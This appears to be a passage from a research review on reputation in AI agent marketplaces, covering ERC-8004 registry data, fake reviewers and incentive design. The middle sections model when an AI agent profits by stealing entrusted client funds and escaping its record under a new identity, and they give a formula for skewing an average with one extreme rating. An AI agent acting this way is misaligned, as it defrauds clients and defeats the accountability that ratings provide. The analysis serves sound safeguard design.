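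Some agents were also prominent because of their position. In a star-shaped network, where messages pass through a central agent, the most active 10% of agents supplied 32% of the effort, compared with 17% in a chain. But their share was also 32% when every agent could reach every other, so effort could be concentrated without a central agent.

The agents kept no memory between runs, so none of this amounts to lasting lock-in. One network design did select peers by reputation, but the study's tables include no concentration figure for it.

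Concentration was associated with poor results when agents produced more disagreements than they resolved. Among the busiest runs, 68% failed. Venkatesh and Cui's remedy forces agents to combine their work without changing their weights. For each chain of claims, the software estimates how much disagreement has built up and subtracts the number of merges so far. If the difference exceeds its usual level by one standard deviation, the software has the agents combine the open branches into one claim before continuing.

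The rule raised task success by 2% for question answering in a chain of agents and by 12% for planning in densely connected groups, compared with the same groups without it. It also reduced the share of effort that came from the most active agents. Merging requires extra calls to the language model, which may account for some of the gain.

### ERC-8004, a public register of agents and ratings

Agents from different companies need a way to find out about one another before they trade. ERC-8004 is a standard for storing this information on blockchains, and it launched on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three registries:

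- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token. The token points to a file that lists the agent's abilities and how to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings, along with labels for what they measure, such as response time.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work. The researchers found no working version on the main networks by mid-May.

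The standard deliberately leaves it to others to set a rating scale, decide which reviewers to trust and detect fake accounts. Clients can ask for a summary of an agent's ratings, but they must supply the list of reviewers to include. The summary is a plain average that counts old ratings as much as new ones, so anyone who wants older ratings to count less has to add that weighting.

An incumbent's average rating, like the lifetime success rates in the first section, is slow to reflect a decline. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. If its next 500 ratings averaged 50, its average would still be about 88. A newcomer with a single rating of 100 would rank above it even before the decline.

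Xiong and colleagues collected all identity and reputation records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if the money that first funded their accounts traced back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
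| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no file, and nearly half of all registrations came in batches. Owners who added a file later usually did so within a day, so an identity that is still empty after a day will probably stay empty.

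The reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion that they are fake. Groups of linked accounts worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, and one account on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. A shared source of funds does not prove that reviewers are fake, because an exchange or a platform could fund the accounts of many unrelated people.

Few ratings came with evidence of a real transaction. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there commonly use.

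Manipulation is also extremely cheap. To move an average from m to a target τ when an agent has n ratings, a reviewer can submit one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The registry accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent's average down to zero. Limiting ratings to the range 0 to 100 would prevent this, but it would not help most agents much because they have so few ratings. One rating of 100, which costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, is enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90.

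So far, too few of these ratings record any success to show whether early success locks in. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a median instead of an average, limits on each reviewer's influence and proof of a real interaction, but they have not tested these changes together. Proof of payment would make fake records more expensive, but an honest newcomer would need a paying customer before getting a first rating.

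### When it pays to spend a reputation

Even a genuine record can be dangerous if an agent can profit by betraying the trust it has earned. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its ratings improve and its record grows longer. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or keeps part of the money clients have entrusted to it. If it steals, it can escape its bad record by taking a new identity.

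Whether the agent cheats depends on how much it can steal, how much it earns honestly, how much a new identity costs and how much it values future income. The model assumes that clients respond to the record in a fixed way, without considering that an agent with a lot of business may be about to cheat.

In the simplest case, reputation changes so slowly that we can treat it as constant. Measure an agent's business v as a fraction of the maximum. Using Gatta and colleagues' baseline values, an honest agent earns 6% of v in each period, a thief takes 70% of v once, and a new identity costs 0.05 and brings in business of only 0.01. If next period's income counts β times as much as this period's, then

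value of honesty = 0.06v / (1 − β)

value of stealing = 0.7v − 0.05 + β × 0.0006 / (1 − β).

The last term is the honest income from the new identity.

| Agent's business (v) | Honesty, β = 0.90 | Stealing, β = 0.90 | Honesty, β = 0.95 | Stealing, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

When β is 0.90, stealing pays once the agent has more than about 45% of the maximum business. When β is 0.95, it never pays. In general, a better reputation increases the temptation to steal if the share an agent can steal exceeds the total value of its future fees per unit of business. Here the condition is 0.7 > 0.06/(1 − β). Gatta and colleagues note that β is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, because the next fee comes sooner.

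The simple case also assumes that a new identity never grows. If an established agent could rebuild its reputation, stealing would become more attractive.

The results give a reason to limit an agent's weight even if the agent earned it. In the example with β at 0.90, capping each agent's business at 40% of the maximum would remove the temptation to steal and leave more work for newcomers. But the cap would have to apply to owners, because someone with several agents could steal through all of them at once.

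A thief may not need a new identity. If reputation is a plain average of ratings from 0 to 100, an agent with 1,000 perfect ratings still has 99.9 after one rating of zero. Gatta and colleagues show that stealing is more attractive when the agent keeps much of its reputation afterwards. In their numerical solutions, forcing a thief to start over generally reduced the range of reputations at which stealing was worthwhile.

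They also consider a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it steals. Suppose holding the deposit costs 2% of its value each period. In the example with β at 0.90, a deposit of about 7% of the agent's business would make honesty the better choice at every size. Honest newcomers have to be able to afford the stake, and tying up money in it lowers the return on honest work. These results come from a model, so they show how the incentives interact but not how often real agents would steal.

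### Helping newcomers without rewarding fakes

Placeholder identities make it harder to guarantee newcomers a share of influence. AgentRank-UC, the ranking system in *Internet 3.0*, gives every agent a positive baseline. If a marketplace divided this kind of baseline equally among all ERC-8004 identities on Ethereum, 97% of it would go to identities without a valid file and a listed service. Anyone could also claim a larger share by registering more identities.

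AgentRank-UC limits a new identity's influence at first and raises it over several reporting periods. A new agent can gain influence sooner by putting down a stake or proving that it runs on trusted hardware. Both routes protect the ranking, but they favour newcomers who have money or trusted hardware.

The baseline, like any floor, helps an agent build a record only if it leads clients to try that agent. This happens if clients choose agents at random in proportion to rank, but not if they always choose the top agent.

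AgentRank-UC combines how often clients choose an agent with how well it performs, and results lose half their weight every one to seven days. Like Colony's half-life, this suits busy agents better than quiet ones. For an agent with ten jobs a day, a one-day half-life makes the success rate about as noisy as an average of 30 jobs, and a seven-day half-life about as noisy as an average of 200. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the typical error is about 7 percentage points with a one-day half-life and 3 with a seven-day half-life. In simulations with sudden changes in performance and attempts at manipulation, AgentRank-UC did better than ranking by popularity or performance alone.

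AgentCity, a proposed economy of AI agents, bans agents from buying reputation so that a rich newcomer can't purchase the standing that others had to earn. This rule is hard to enforce if identities can change hands. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so whoever buys it also gets its ratings. Banning transfers would also block legitimate uses. One registration account on Base transferred 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it had received, apparently as part of a platform that sets up agents for its users.

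AgentCity also multiplies rewards according to reputation. Even if money can't buy reputation directly, agents that spend these larger rewards on more computing power may compound their early success, as in the loop that Reid and colleagues warn of. To limit this, a designer could use reputation to decide which agent gets a job but pay every agent the same for the same result.

Established agents could instead endorse newcomers. An endorsement can add information missing from a newcomer's record, for example if the endorser has tested the newcomer privately. But endorsements mean little if endorsers lose nothing by giving them. On Base, all 957 ratings labelled "miner-vouch" had the same positive value, so they could not distinguish good agents from bad ones. Making endorsers share the penalty when a newcomer fails would encourage them to be careful. It would also give established agents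 power over who enters, and they have little reason to endorse a serious rival.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests giving agents equal starting amounts of a virtual currency, so that a user's wealth does not decide how well their agent can bargain. This removes an unfair advantage at the start but does less for agents that arrive later. Suppose 1,000 agents start with 100 coins each, and the economy then grows to a million coins. A newcomer with 100 coins would have 0.01% of the total, a tenth of each founder's starting share. Later endowments would have to grow with the economy, and each person could claim only one.

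The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Researchers have tried Venkatesh and Cui's merging rule and Zhang and Krishnamurthy's message weights with real language models, and have tried AgentRank-UC in simulation. Gatta and colleagues' model supports the use of stakes. The case for endorsements, unsellable reputation and equal endowments still rests mainly on argument.

### What carries over to a new version

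Like the makers of Metaculus bots, an ERC-8004 owner can change the program behind a name and keep its record, by pointing the identity to a new file. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that changing an agent's instructions alone could change its influence, and agents in Economy of Minds differed only in their prompts. A useful description for clients would therefore cover the new program's instructions and tools as well as its language model.

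To count an earlier version's results for less, a marketplace can carry over the old success rate but reduce the amount of evidence behind it. Suppose the old version succeeded in 900 of 1,000 jobs, and the new one succeeds in 12 of its first 20. The estimated success rate depends on how much of the old record still counts:

| Treatment of the old record | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep all 1,000 results | 89% |
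| Count it as 20 results | 75% |
| Discard it | 60% |

Counting all the results of earlier versions in full would hide a likely decline, but discarding them would leave only 20 jobs to judge by. The right discount depends on how well the results of earlier versions have predicted those of later ones. A marketplace could measure this for each developer by briefly giving the old and new versions the same jobs, as Metaculus did with pairs of bots.

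A record of theft should not fade in the same way. Otherwise, an owner could reduce the penalty for cheating by changing the agent's model. A marketplace can avoid this by attaching evidence about quality to the version and evidence about misconduct to the owner. That requires knowing who the owner is, which ERC-8004 does not guarantee. Even honest records may not be reliable guides on other blockchains. Agents can list their identities on other chains, but nobody verifies these links, and Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different chains.

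Copies of an agent raise a separate problem because they can safely share evidence but not weight. If 50 identical copies of a new agent do two jobs each, they provide 100 results about the same program. Pooling those results lets a good newcomer build a record quickly. It also lets every client learn from one copy's failure, provided the copies really are identical and do similar work.

If each copy of an agent inherits the original's full weight, its owner can gain influence by making more copies. Suppose five agents have 20% of the weight each, and one owner makes nine copies of its agent. If all ten have the original's weight, that owner would hold 71% of the total. Dividing the original 20% among the ten agents keeps the owner's share at 20%.

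Dividing the weight also makes statistical sense, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of ten copies have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their answers reduces the error variance by only 9%, so the ten are equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents. If a marketplace counted them as ten, a newcomer who disagreed with them would appear to be outvoted by ten independent agents.
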